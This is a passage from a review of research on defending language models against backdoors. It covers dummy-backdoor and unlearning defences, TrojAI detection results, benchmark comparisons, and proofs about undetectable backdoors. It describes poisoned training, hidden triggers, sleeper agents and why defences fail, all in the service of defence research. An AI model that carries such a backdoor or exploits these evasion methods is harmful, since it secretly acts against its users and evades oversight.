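Clean tuning on 128 examples was much less effective. Against the sentence-structure trigger, it left an attack success rate of 94.5% on Llama and 79.8% on Qwen. The results are also encouraging because the defender's triggers and responses were very different from most of the attacker's.

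The drop in instruction following is clearest on Qwen. A version that had never been poisoned followed 90.4% of the instructions, and the defended models scored 9 to 14 points lower. Most of that drop was already present in the attacked models, but the defence added to it every time. The defence would also make models trained on clean datasets worse, because MB-Defense adds its own poison before anyone knows whether an attacker has done so.

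### Dummy backdoors

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, June 2026) presents a related method that also works for someone who has downloaded a finished model. The defender must know what kind of behaviour the attacker wants but doesn't need to know the trigger. In the main experiments, the attacker's backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests.

The defender first creates the dummy backdoor by tuning the model on 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic", each with a compliant answer. The same tuning includes harmful requests without the word, each with a refusal, so that the model doesn't stop refusing altogether. The defender then tunes the model on 200 requests that contain "BadMagic", each with a refusal. The defender does not use the attacker's trigger in either step.

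The table shows results on finished models. Utility is the MT-Bench helpfulness score, out of 10.

| Model | Attacker's trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Utility before | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random string | 83.84% | 1.01% | 5.30 | 5.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Shakespearean style | 92.93% | 7.07% | 5.21 | 5.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sentence structure | 77.78% | 2.02% | 5.04 | 5.19 |
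| Qwen2.5-7B | Random string | 84.85% | 1.01% | 5.22 | 5.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Shakespearean style | 87.88% | 3.03% | 5.05 | 5.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sentence structure | 74.75% | 1.01% | 5.16 | 5.34 |
| Mistral-7B | Random string | 77.78% | 0% | 4.63 | 4.04 |
| Mistral-7B | Shakespearean style | 86.87% | 1.01% | 4.58 | 4.04 |
| Mistral-7B | Sentence structure | 54.55% | 0% | 4.60 | 4.16 |

Mistral lost about half a point of utility in each case, although Iwahana and colleagues describe the effect on utility as insubstantial. The method also removed three backdoors at once and substantially reduced the attack success rate on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

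Some of this effect could come from the extra refusal training rather than the dummy backdoor. Tuning Llama only on harmful requests with refusals left attack success rates of 58%, 88% and 24% for the three triggers, so refusal training alone does not explain the result. A closer comparison would be to train the model to refuse requests with "BadMagic" without planting the dummy backdoor.

The figures for writing style probably overstate the backdoor's effect. In further tests, the researchers used Biblical style as the dummy trigger. Before they planted it, harmful requests in that style already avoided a refusal 72% to 86% of the time, in models whose only backdoor responded to a random string or a sentence structure. Biblical style alone evidently stops the models from refusing, or stops the researchers' keyword test from recognising refusals. The same may be true of Shakespearean style,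 in which case the defence partly restored ordinary refusals instead of removing a backdoor.

### Do backdoors share machinery?

To check their premise, Iwahana and colleagues measured how each trigger changes the model's activations. For a trigger t, the average change in a layer is

TAC(t) = average over prompts x of [h(x with t) − h(x)]

They compared pairs of triggers by the cosine of the angle between their changes, which is 1 when the changes point in the same direction. From the middle layers on, the cosine was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, and still 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types, such as a word and a style.

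The similarity could arise only because both triggers lead to similar harmful answers, so the researchers also compared the backdoors with jailbreak phrases from GCG. In 16 cases where all three methods produced nearly the same answer, the two backdoors changed the activations in ways more similar to each other than to GCG's changes. With so few cases, this is modest evidence that the backdoors share a mechanism. It also suggests that if DeCNIP's search returns a jailbreak phrase instead of the planted trigger, DeCNIP may weaken neurons that the backdoor does not use.

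The shared machinery seems to depend on the target behaviour. When the dummy backdoor produced an insult and the attacker's made the model comply with harmful requests, removing the dummy barely lowered the attacker's ASR. The method worked when both backdoors produced the same insult, and on Mistral it cut the ASR for the random string from 100% to 1.5%, although utility also fell from 4.56 to 3.99. Iwahana and colleagues suggest that a defender who doesn't know the target behaviour could plant several dummies for different behaviours, though this could damage the model more. They note that an attacker could try to build a backdoor whose activation changes differ from a dummy's, but they did not test any adaptive attack.

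### Three related methods

*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) also plants known triggers and then makes the model unlearn them, on the assumption that this will remove the attacker's backdoor too. Rachapudi and colleagues say this assumption has not been validated. They tested the method, under the name Locphylax, against their own BackFlush. Their triggers included typos, repeated words and phrases, and the target behaviours included hate speech and false news. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) and the accuracy on clean inputs.

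| Model | No defence | *Backdoor Collapse* | BackFlush with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 93.60% / 98.32% | 13.28% / 98.10% | 0.98% / 98.58% |
| Llama | 93.27% / 95.49% | 27.12% / 87.77% | 0.83% / 97.04% |
| Qwen | 98.53% / 91.32% | 22.88% / 90.13% | 0.73% / 90.19% |

*Backdoor Collapse* removed most of the backdoor's effect but left far more of it than BackFlush did. BackFlush's own developers reported this comparison, and their paper gives inconsistent sizes for the Llama and Qwen models.

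Unlike the other methods, BackFlush adds and removes material that contains no trigger, which in these tests was ordinary science questions. If that is enough to remove a backdoor, a dummy backdoor may not be necessary, and part of the success of dummy methods may come from disrupting the model and retraining it on clean data. The disruption can also make the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. In the plain version of BackFlush, perplexity on simple stories rose from 5.5–5.8 to 9.2–11.4. With rotation, it rose only to 6.1–7.3.

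Rachapudi and colleagues' detection test offers some evidence that backdoors share mechanisms inside the model. They train a suspect model and a clean one on a new backdoor and compare their losses at the start. A small Llama model started with a lower loss than the clean one, whether it already had one backdoor or nine. However, having been trained to produce hate speech might make any similar text easier for a model to learn, whatever the trigger.

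P2P ("poison-to-poison"), a 2025 method, trains the model to associate the defender's own triggers with safe responses. The defender's poison teaches the desired behaviour from the start, so no second stage is needed to remove a bad one. Like the dummy methods, P2P depends on this training generalising to a trigger the defender has never seen.

### When unlearning one trigger removes others

Bouger and colleagues tested directly whether removing one backdoor removes others. In a study from June 2026, they gave Llama and Qwen models eight backdoors each:

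- switching to French or to German
- continuing with a positive or a negative description
- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- writing in capitals or in lower case

They then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model on ordinary web text, with that backdoor's trigger inserted into 1% of the samples and the text after it left unchanged. This took 20 training steps, or about 200 samples with the trigger. The same training without any trigger left the backdoors intact, so simple forgetting does not explain the results.

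On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing either of the backdoors that changed the case of the text. In the larger Gaperon model, removing the lower-case backdoor that the researchers had added after pretraining also weakened the language backdoors, which date from pretraining.

Fixed-sentence backdoors were the clear exception. They still worked almost every time after any other type was removed, and even removing "Bob" did not reliably remove "Alice", or the reverse. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor did have some effect on other types. That might help to explain why MB-Defense, which plants fixed strings of words, could remove rudeness. But Iwahana and colleagues' failed test also went from a fixed phrase to a more general behaviour, so the direction of transfer can't be the whole explanation.

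To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues compared how much each removal changed the different parts of the model. If d̄ᵢ(l) is the average change that removal i makes to the activations of component l, the distance between removals i and j is

CASD(i, j) = Σ over components l of |d̄ᵢ(l) − d̄ⱼ(l)|

They measured this on prompts containing the trigger of the backdoor they hoped to suppress. The closer a removal's changes were to those that removing that backdoor directly would have made, the lower the remaining ASR. The rank correlation between this distance and the ASR averaged between 0.88 and 0.95 for the Llama and Qwen models, and was 0.72 for the larger Gaperon model. The ASR usually stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply.

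The correlation doesn't show that similar changes cause the transfer. Two models that have both stopped writing French will have more similar activations than a pair in which only one has stopped. The distance also compares only the size of the changes, not their direction. And a defender can't calculate it for an unknown backdoor, because this requires the trigger and a model from which that backdoor has already been removed.

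The triggers were also similar, each consisting of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", so the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of rare words in general. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge this and leave more complex triggers to future work. The results therefore provide little evidence on whether removing a rare-word trigger would disable one that depends on topic or input length. The tests also used base models, which had not been through instruction tuning.

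Microsoft's scanner and ConfGuard are best at detecting fixed-sentence backdoors, which resisted this kind of removal. A defender who recovers the trigger for one can use NEEDLE or overwriting instead of a dummy backdoor. Dummy backdoors are most useful when the target behaviour varies in wording, but the defender then has to guess the behaviour well enough to imitate it.

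## How well do defences hold up in independent tests?

Independent tests confirm that detectors can find some backdoors in small language models if both the trigger and the response are fixed phrases. When the wording of the response varied, detectors in the largest test did little better than guessing. Removal methods are also unreliable. A method that eliminates a backdoor in one model may leave another backdoor almost untouched.

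### TrojAI's hidden models

The largest test was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026), describes its design and results. "Trojan" is the programme's word for a backdoor. TrojAI was designed for a buyer who receives a finished model from an outside supplier, so it did not test ways of filtering training data.

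Testers from the US standards institute NIST and three other institutions trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models' tasks ranged from recognising traffic signs to detecting malware. In each round, research teams received some labelled models to develop their detectors on, and NIST kept the rest hidden. The teams submitted their detectors as programs, which NIST ran on the hidden models without an internet connection. A team saw its scores but not the hidden models, so it could not examine a suspicious model by hand. Teams could resubmit about every 12 hours and might gradually tune a detector to the test models, so NIST kept a further "holdout" set to check for this.

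The rounds for large language models were much smaller than those for images. The first detection round had 12 models for development and 12 for testing, the second had 11 and 136, and the removal round had 2 and 21. The largest models had 9 billion parameters. The testers made all the models by tuning public ones, because training from scratch would have cost too much. Tuning a public model makes weight analysis easier, since a detector can compare the suspect model with its source.

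Each detector outputs a probability p that a model has a backdoor. TrojAI first scored these probabilities by cross-entropy, which is −log p for a backdoored model and −log(1 − p) for a clean one, so lower is better. A detector that always outputs 50% scores 0.69. Outputting 90% for a clean model scores 2.3, and outputting 100% gives an infinite score. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid such penalties, so the programme switched to AUROC, calculated over models instead of inputs.

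### Fixed and varied responses

In the first language-model round, in April 2024, two teams reached a perfect AUROC of 1.00 with trigger inversion. One team, led by Purdue University, developed BAIT, which tries to reconstruct a fixed target response. BAIT's inventors report that it also scored 1.00 on a revised version of the round, at the first attempt and without tuning. In their own tests on 125 models, its average AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five other search methods that they adapted for the task. The hidden test therefore supports the inventors' results, at least for backdoors of this kind.

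However, the backdoors in that round were unusually easy to find, because the trigger and the response were fixed and the models had memorised them. For example, a model given the word "mercury" would complete the trigger phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". Twelve test models are also too few to establish how often a detector fails.

The testers then made the responses harder to recognise. They kept fixed trigger phrases but trained models to change the meaning of an answer instead of repeating a set sentence. One model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised an invented product related to the question. Some of the advertisements it wrote were not in its training data.

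In the second detection round, in October 2024, the detectors' AUROC was below 0.6 and their cross-entropy was above 1.0. Answering 50% for every model would have given a better cross-entropy. The testers had also changed the training data, so the varied responses may not explain the whole drop.

Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with fixed responses, although in the company's own tests. The month before, Reese and colleagues had concluded that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete. That conclusion is therefore too strong for fixed responses, but the October round supports their pessimism about responses that vary in wording.

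### Do detectors work on other models?

A detector can do well in one round by learning features peculiar to that round's models. To check for this, the testers ran detectors from each of three image rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, on the models from the other two. One team's detector did well in the December 2020 round but poorly on the models from the other rounds. Another team's later detectors generalised better than its early ones.

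The testers also looked for overfitting within the February 2021 round. Detectors often did better on the released models than on the hidden ones, so they had partly overfitted to the released models. But they did about as well on the holdout models as on the test models, which suggests that the teams had not tuned them to the test set through repeated submissions. These comparisons covered only image classifiers. The teams had to do considerable extra work to adapt a method from images to text, and a method that worked on one often failed on the other.

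Across several kinds of task, detection accuracy also depended on the learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the training data. The teams did worse on newer model architectures too. A detector's published accuracy therefore may not hold for a model from a different supplier.

Combining detectors helped. Testers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory trained a program to combine the best detector from each team, and the combination had a lower cross-entropy than the best single detector in 10 of the first 11 rounds. In one round on sentiment classifiers, cross-entropy fell from 0.252 to 0.134. The detectors evidently made different mistakes. But training the combination required models already known to be clean or backdoored, and few defenders have many of those.

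### Weak backdoors and natural ones

TrojAI's results do not clearly show that backdoors that work only occasionally are harder to detect. In a reinforcement-learning round, detectors were right about 84.6% of the time on models whose backdoor always worked and 89.5% of the time on the rest. The margins of error overlap, and the second group may include backdoors that failed only rarely. In the image round of September 2022, the testers built triggers to work almost every time, so good results on those models provide little evidence about how well detectors find backdoors with a low attack success rate (ASR).

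Clean models can also have weaknesses that resemble backdoors. If most of the cows in an image classifier's training data stand on grass, the classifier may learn to associate grass with cows. TrojAI calls such accidental shortcuts "natural trojans". An attacker could exploit one without tampering with the model, and a trigger search might find one and wrongly flag the model as backdoored.

To measure this problem, the testers took clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers and searched for small patches that would make each one misread a sign. Some searches on the backdoored models rediscovered the planted trigger. Among patches that worked more than 80% of the time on a type of sign with a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong label as that trigger. After the testers excluded these rediscoveries, the remaining patches worked about equally well on clean and backdoored models, but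 less reliably than the planted triggers.

The testers concluded that natural weaknesses had probably not distorted the programme's scores, though an attacker could still use them. Ordinary errors were a bigger problem, because a badly trained model that often confuses two classes can look as if it has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe false positives as a major difficulty throughout the programme. The testers tried to reduce them by making their models as accurate as possible, so models trained with less care might produce more false positives.

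### Removing backdoors from hidden models

TrojAI scored removal methods by "fidelity", which for language models is

fidelity = [(ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before] × (MMLU after / MMLU before)

MMLU, a general-knowledge test, measures clean performance here. For a clean model, one that never had a backdoor, the score's first factor is set to 1, so the score depends only on how much of its MMLU result the model keeps. This case matters because a defender may apply a defence to a clean model.

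The table shows four of the seven entries on the programme's leaderboard in December 2024. The percentages are averages over the hidden models.

| Entry | ASR after treatment | MMLU, backdoored models | MMLU, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fidelity | 66.3% | 57.9% | 57.6% | 0.52 |
| Second-highest fidelity | 58.6% | 53.4% | 51.0% | 0.51 |
| NIST's example program | 76.1% | 59.1% | 59.0% | 0.45 |
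| Lowest ASR | 40.5% | 25.1% | 25.1% | 0.30 |

The MMLU averages imply that 12 of the 21 hidden models had backdoors and nine were clean. A program that returned every model unchanged would therefore score 1 on each clean model and 0 on each backdoored one, for an average fidelity of 0.43. The best entry scored 0.52, only 0.09 higher.

The formula also implies that the ASR before treatment was about 80%, so the best entry removed less than a fifth of it. The entry with the lowest ASR reduced the models' MMLU score to 25%, which is what guessing achieves on a test with four choices per question. The second-best entry lowered the score of clean models to 51%, compared with 59% for the example program. That is a substantial loss with no benefit, since clean models have no backdoor to remove.

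Backdoor removal worked better on image classifiers than on language models. A method from the research institute SRI, which corrects a model's activations as the model runs, reached a fidelity of at least 0.94 on hidden traffic-sign classifiers. SRI had developed the method on 288 other classifiers, half of them with backdoors, whereas teams in the language-model round had only two example models.

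Reese and colleagues conclude that removing backdoors completely is still an unsolved problem. The methods in the programme can reduce the threat, but a defender cannot be certain that a treated model is clean.

### Side-by-side comparisons

TrojAI ranked teams on a common set of models, while public benchmarks compare published attacks and defences under the same conditions. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 200 experiments with eight attacks on six models, from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, and includes seven defences. It found the defences largely ineffective, particularly against backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. These results predate Microsoft's scanner, dummy backdoors and the other methods published in 2026.

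The benchmark also includes clean models for comparison. The table gives the success rate of harmful requests that contained a trigger. The figures for backdoored models are averages over five data-poisoning attacks.

| Model | Clean model | Backdoored model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 26.3% | 84.2% | 57.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 15.8% | 89.8% | 74.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.7% | 84.4% | 52.7 |
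| Mistral-7B | 83.2% | 88.9% | 5.7 |

The original Mistral model already complied with most harmful requests, so the backdoors increased its compliance only a little. A defence that fully restored the original model would still leave an attack success rate of 83% and seem to have failed.

The strength of a backdoor also depends heavily on its trigger. When the goal was to slant the sentiment of Llama-2-7B's answers, the backdoor worked 65% of the time with an inserted word as the trigger, but only 5% of the time with the year "2024". A defence tested only on the "2024" backdoor would have almost nothing to remove. Li, Huang and colleagues add that even backdoors with low success rates can make jailbreaks considerably more effective.

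More recently, *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) tested existing defences against conventional backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. The table shows the attack success rate for three of these backdoors. The first two were in Llama-3.1-8B, and the third was a publicly released sleeper agent built on Mistral-7B.

| Defence | Ordinary tuned backdoor | Long trigger | Sleeper agent |
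|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 97.1% | 93.2% |
| Further safety training | 0% | 14.4% | 92.0% |
| BEEAR | 0.5% | 3.8% | 0% |
| CROW | 7.2% | 75.5% | 59.5% |
| Wanda (removing unimportant weights) | 74.0% | 85.6% | 0% |
| Changing how the model chooses words | 88.5% | 95.7% | – |
| Storing weights with 4-bit precision | 97.1% | 96.2% | – |

Safety training eliminated the ordinary backdoor but hardly affected the sleeper agent, which fits the original sleeper-agents experiment. Wanda did the reverse, so testing these methods on only one of the three backdoors would have produced a quite different ranking. CROW, which smooths the changes between a model's layers, was also much less effective against the long trigger than against the ordinary one.

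BEEAR, which imitates the trigger's effect inside the model, was the most consistent of the methods in the table. Its inventors had claimed that it could remove sleeper-agent backdoors, but had tested this on only 17 tasks. Its success against the sleeper agent here supports their claim. But it failed on a backdoor planted in Llama-2-7B through poisoned human feedback. The inventors had reduced the ASR of a backdoor of this type from 95% to below 1%, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' test the ASR rose from 27% to 39% after BEEAR. The two results are hard to compare because the backdoor in the second test was weak to begin with, but the increase is still a bad sign for the defence.

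In another example, a backdoor supplied as an adapter had an ASR of 97.6%, but the model also complied with 98.1% of harmful requests without the trigger, so this was a general loss of safety more than a backdoor. BEEAR left the ASR at 89.9%, while further safety training cut it to 0.5%. A researcher who did not test requests without the trigger could mistake the drop to 0.5% for successful backdoor removal.

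Independent results differed most from the inventors' own for BEAT, which checks whether a user's input stops the model from refusing a separate harmful request, called the probe. In Yi and colleagues' main tests, BEAT caught every triggered input with a false positive rate of 5%. At the same false positive rate, Zhang and colleagues obtained the following detection rates with probes from two collections of harmful requests.

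| Backdoor | Probes from AdvBench | Probes from Malicious Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuned backdoor, Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 0% |
| Long trigger, Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 3% |
| Poisoned human feedback, Llama-2-7B | 100% | 5% |
| Sleeper agent, Mistral-7B | 98% | 0% |

BEAT did well on two of the four backdoors with one set of probes and failed on all four with the other. A poor choice of probe could explain part of the difference, since BEAT's inventors tell defenders to choose one that the model consistently refuses. Bias is a less likely explanation, because Zhang and colleagues were proposing their own attack and would have benefited if BEAT had caught the older attacks.

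### Mixing attacks and defences from different stages

Most papers test a defence against attacks at the stage for which it was designed. In their May 2026 survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues also tested other combinations, using the same hardware and evaluation rules throughout. They distinguish three stages:

- Before tuning, an attacker may tamper with the base model, and a defender may try to make it resistant to later poisoning.
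- During tuning, the attacker may poison the data, and the defender may restrict how the weights change.
- After tuning, the attacker may distribute a malicious adapter, and the defender may scan or repair the finished model.

Five sets of experiments paired attacks from one stage with defences from another. The defences rarely worked outside their own stage. How well they worked also depended on the model's architecture and on whether the model had received safety training. A good result on a base model may therefore not carry over to its instruction-tuned version.

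The survey also found that some weight-editing attacks that had succeeded on earlier models were less effective on modern open models. BadEdit, a weight-editing attack, had reached success rates near 100% on GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) using only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. *BackdoorLLM* likewise reports that larger models resist weight poisoning better. Newer editing techniques, such as Microsoft's Lazarus, may still succeed where older ones fail.

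Cross-lingual transfer, in which poisoned examples in one language create a backdoor that also works in others, also failed. Earlier research had reported almost perfect transfer in larger models, but Li and colleagues found none in the models they tested, which had 1 to 4 billion parameters. If the earlier reports are right, testing only small models would miss the danger. Across the survey's experiments, however, attacks did not become steadily more or less effective as models grew.

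Any defence will appear to stop an attack that doesn't work on the chosen model, so testers need to measure the attack success rate (ASR) on that model before applying the defence.

### What the tests leave out

Few tests of defences use large models. TrojAI stopped at 9 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues' comparisons of conventional backdoors used models with 7 to 12 billion. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests CROW and CleanGen on Llama-2-7B, with some results on the 13-billion-parameter version. It notes that much of the earlier work on backdoors and defences also used Llama-2-7B. Keeping the model fixed makes it easier to isolate the effect of the trigger or the poisoning rate. But Llama-2 dates from 2023, and the survey's results show that generalising from one model to another is risky.

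The triggers in most tests are also easier than those a defender might face. TrojAI's teams did not know the triggers in the hidden models, but all the text triggers were inserted words or short phrases rather than changes to a whole text, such as its writing style. The teams could also study example models with backdoors. Some defences need such examples to work, and Reese and colleagues question whether a defender would realistically have them, since an attacker would not reveal the trigger or the poisoning method.

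Zhang and colleagues measured only compliance with harmful requests, so their good results for BEEAR do not show that it would remove a more open-ended target behaviour, such as slanted answers about a politician. TrojAI's advertisements were closer to that kind of behaviour, and the detectors failed on them.

Many evaluations also omit adaptive attacks, although Reese and colleagues warn that these can easily defeat defences based on heuristics.

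## Why do defences lag behind attacks?

Defences lag mainly in coverage, as some kinds of backdoor have no reliable defence. A defender who does not know the trigger also cannot show that a treated model is clean. Defences lag partly because the attacker's task is narrower than the defender's. Researchers have also proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect, but the proofs assume that the attacker controls the training rather than only contributing poisoned data.

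### One trigger against all possible triggers

A defender has to allow for any trigger an attacker might choose, because the attacker needs only one that works. For AI agents, the possible triggers extend beyond the prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists the names of connected tools, the agent's permissions and information that builds up over several turns. A model could therefore pass every test in a chat window and still misbehave once a company connects it to the company's email.

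*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this argument. It treats detection as a statistical test and shows that no detector can work against every attacker, except when the data can take very few different values. A detector therefore has to assume something about the attack. BAIT, for example, assumes that the target response is always the same. Detectors for particular kinds of backdoor are still possible under the theorem, and the paper points out that they exist.

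The argument is weaker for defences that do not have to search through possible triggers. ConfGuard checks the model's confidence in its answer, and BEEAR imitates the trigger's effect inside the model. Attackers are also constrained, because the model has to learn the trigger from the poisoned examples, perform normally on clean inputs and retain the backdoor through any later training. A trigger that is hard to find may have other drawbacks. For instance, a trigger based on input length leaves no suspicious words for a filter to catch, but ordinary users can set it off in a long conversation.

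### No list of wrong answers

For the film-review classifier, a defender needs only two searches for a trigger, one for each possible answer. A classifier with ten classes needs ten searches, or 90 if the backdoor only changes one particular class into another. A chatbot has no list of possible answers, so a defender who cannot name the target behaviour has nothing to measure while searching for the trigger.

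The best evidence for this argument is that TrojAI's detection scores dropped once the responses varied in wording, although the testers had also changed the training data.

However, a defender can look for only the most harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code, instead of listing every wrong answer. BEEAR and dummy backdoors both worked well when the defender had correctly guessed the kind of behaviour. The argument that defenders do not know what to look for is strongest for harmful behaviours that are hard to specify, such as a slight slant in answers about a politician.

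### Missing data and reference models

People who download a model rarely receive its training data, and they may have no clean model to compare it with. Without either, they cannot easily tell whether an odd response comes from an attacker or from ordinary training.

Better access does not always solve the problem, though, and the kind of backdoor can evidently matter more. Raghuram and colleagues had the whole training set, but their word counts ranked the trigger low when few examples were poisoned. Microsoft's scanner found most fixed-response backdoors without training data or a reference model.

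Even defences with mathematical guarantees may need trusted data. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) presents a statistical test for protecting a clean dataset from poisoned additions. The test needs some examples the defender already knows are clean, and the paper does not establish how few would be enough.

### Checking a repair

A defender who does not know the trigger cannot tell whether a repair has worked, and random tests will probably miss the backdoor. If a trigger occurs in one in every million ordinary prompts, a test of 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of including it.

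A repair that removes a planted test backdoor can still leave another backdoor intact. No experiment has solved this problem. The alternative is to prove that a repair works whatever the trigger, but such proofs exist only for tasks much simpler than a chatbot's.

### A hypothetical scan of 10,000 models

Rare backdoors make even an accurate detector hard to use. Suppose that a public repository holds 10,000 models and 100 of them have backdoors. A detector flags 95% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. It will then flag 95 backdoored models and 495 clean ones, so only about 16% of its alarms are correct. In general, the share of correct alarms is

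pT / [pT + (1 − p)F]

where p is the share of models with backdoors, T the detection rate and F the false positive rate.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real share of backdoored models. The scan would still be useful, because only 5 of the 9,410 unflagged models would have backdoors, about 0.05% compared with 1% of all the models. But someone would have to investigate 590 models to find the 95 backdoored ones. A second detector with the same error rates would raise the share of correct alarms to about 78% if its mistakes were independent of the first detector's. In practice, both detectors might flag the same unusual clean models.

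For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to just under 1%. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%, a tester would have to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm, far more than the 13 in Microsoft's test.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, ask what a dishonest training company could hide from its customer. Suppose, for example, that a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key that lets it turn any rejection into an approval by making a tiny change to the application, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount.

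The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test A can tell a backdoored classifier h̃ from an honestly trained one h. Formally, the difference

|P(A(h̃) = 1) − P(A(h) = 1)|

must be negligible, where A outputs 1 if it judges the classifier to be backdoored. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. A black-box test can only query the classifier, while a white-box test can also read its weights.

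The paper's black-box theorem applies to every training procedure. Like much of modern cryptography, it assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The company adds a check to the classifier that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its digital signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier changes its answer. Without the private key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. But the construction is not designed to hide the check itself, so someone who can read the weights may notice it.

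The white-box theorem is stronger but covers a much narrower class of models. The main example is a network with one hidden layer,

h(x) = sign[Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))]

An honest company chooses the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and trains only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest one draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern and does everything else the same way. Adding the secret key to an input then flips the sign of every cosine, which reverses the answer. Detecting the pattern, with or without the training data, would require solving certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. The paper gives a similar construction for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron, under a different hardness assumption.

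This white-box backdoor has practical weaknesses. The key is the same for every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can work out the key and use it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that an adversary without the key can efficiently find changes at least as powerful as the key's. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the proof requires a single-layer network whose weights come from a known random distribution, a condition pretrained models do not meet.

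Later work extends the result to other models, but with new restrictions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers some language models by using indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique scrambles programs so that, if two programs behave the same way, nobody can efficiently tell which one a scrambled version came from. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the technique is still far too inefficient for practical use, and in this construction even the honest models must contain scrambled programs.

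Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction works for deep networks, and even a test with unlimited computing power does only slightly better than guessing at distinguishing the backdoored version from the clean one. It requires whole-number inputs, a first layer that compresses them with fixed random weights, and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Ordinary language models have a trained first layer, so the theorem does not cover them. The backdoor also has a different effect, making two very different inputs produce almost the same output.

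Further training may not help against a dishonest supplier either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to rebuild any network with one extra layer so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged. A customer who tried to tune it for a new task would notice that it had learned nothing, so this trick would be hard to use on a model that customers expect to adapt.

### Backdoors that a defender can provably stop

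Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. Instead of judging a whole model, the defender has to decide whether one particular input activates a backdoor. The paper defines this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from a class F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
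3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F that gives the wrong answer on x* and differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The defender can read the function's full description. The trigger must be chosen at random, because an attacker who could choose it could make the honest and backdoored cases look the same.

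With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is

max[½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)]

VC(F), the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the functions in F can label in every possible way. Θ stands for a constant factor. The defender can therefore win almost every time if the backdoor affects far fewer than one in VC(F) inputs.

The defence relies on the fact that a backdoor is easier to catch when it affects fewer inputs. The defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect function, fits a new function to the sample and uses it to predict the answer for the suspicious input. They repeat this many times and take a majority vote. If ε, the fraction of inputs affected, is one in a million and each sample has 200,000 inputs, about 82% of the samples contain no affected input. Most of the new functions are therefore fitted without the backdoor, and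 the majority answer shows that the suspect function's answer is unusual.

The general method can take exponentially long, but Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient version exists whenever F is efficiently learnable. For small decision trees, the defence is faster than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer, called a leaf. If inputs are uniformly random, the defender only needs to count the questions the tree asks about an input. A backdoor that changes the answer for very few inputs requires a long path in either the honest or the backdoored tree, which random inputs rarely follow. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one input in a million passes through 30 or more questions.

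However, Christiano and colleagues also prove that if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all reasonably small computer circuits.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show how to remove some backdoors without detecting them. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. Their method builds on an older technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u, y − u, and then the sum of the two results. The chance that any of these three answers is wrong is at most about 45%, so repeating the procedure with new values of u and taking the most common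 result will almost always give the right answer.

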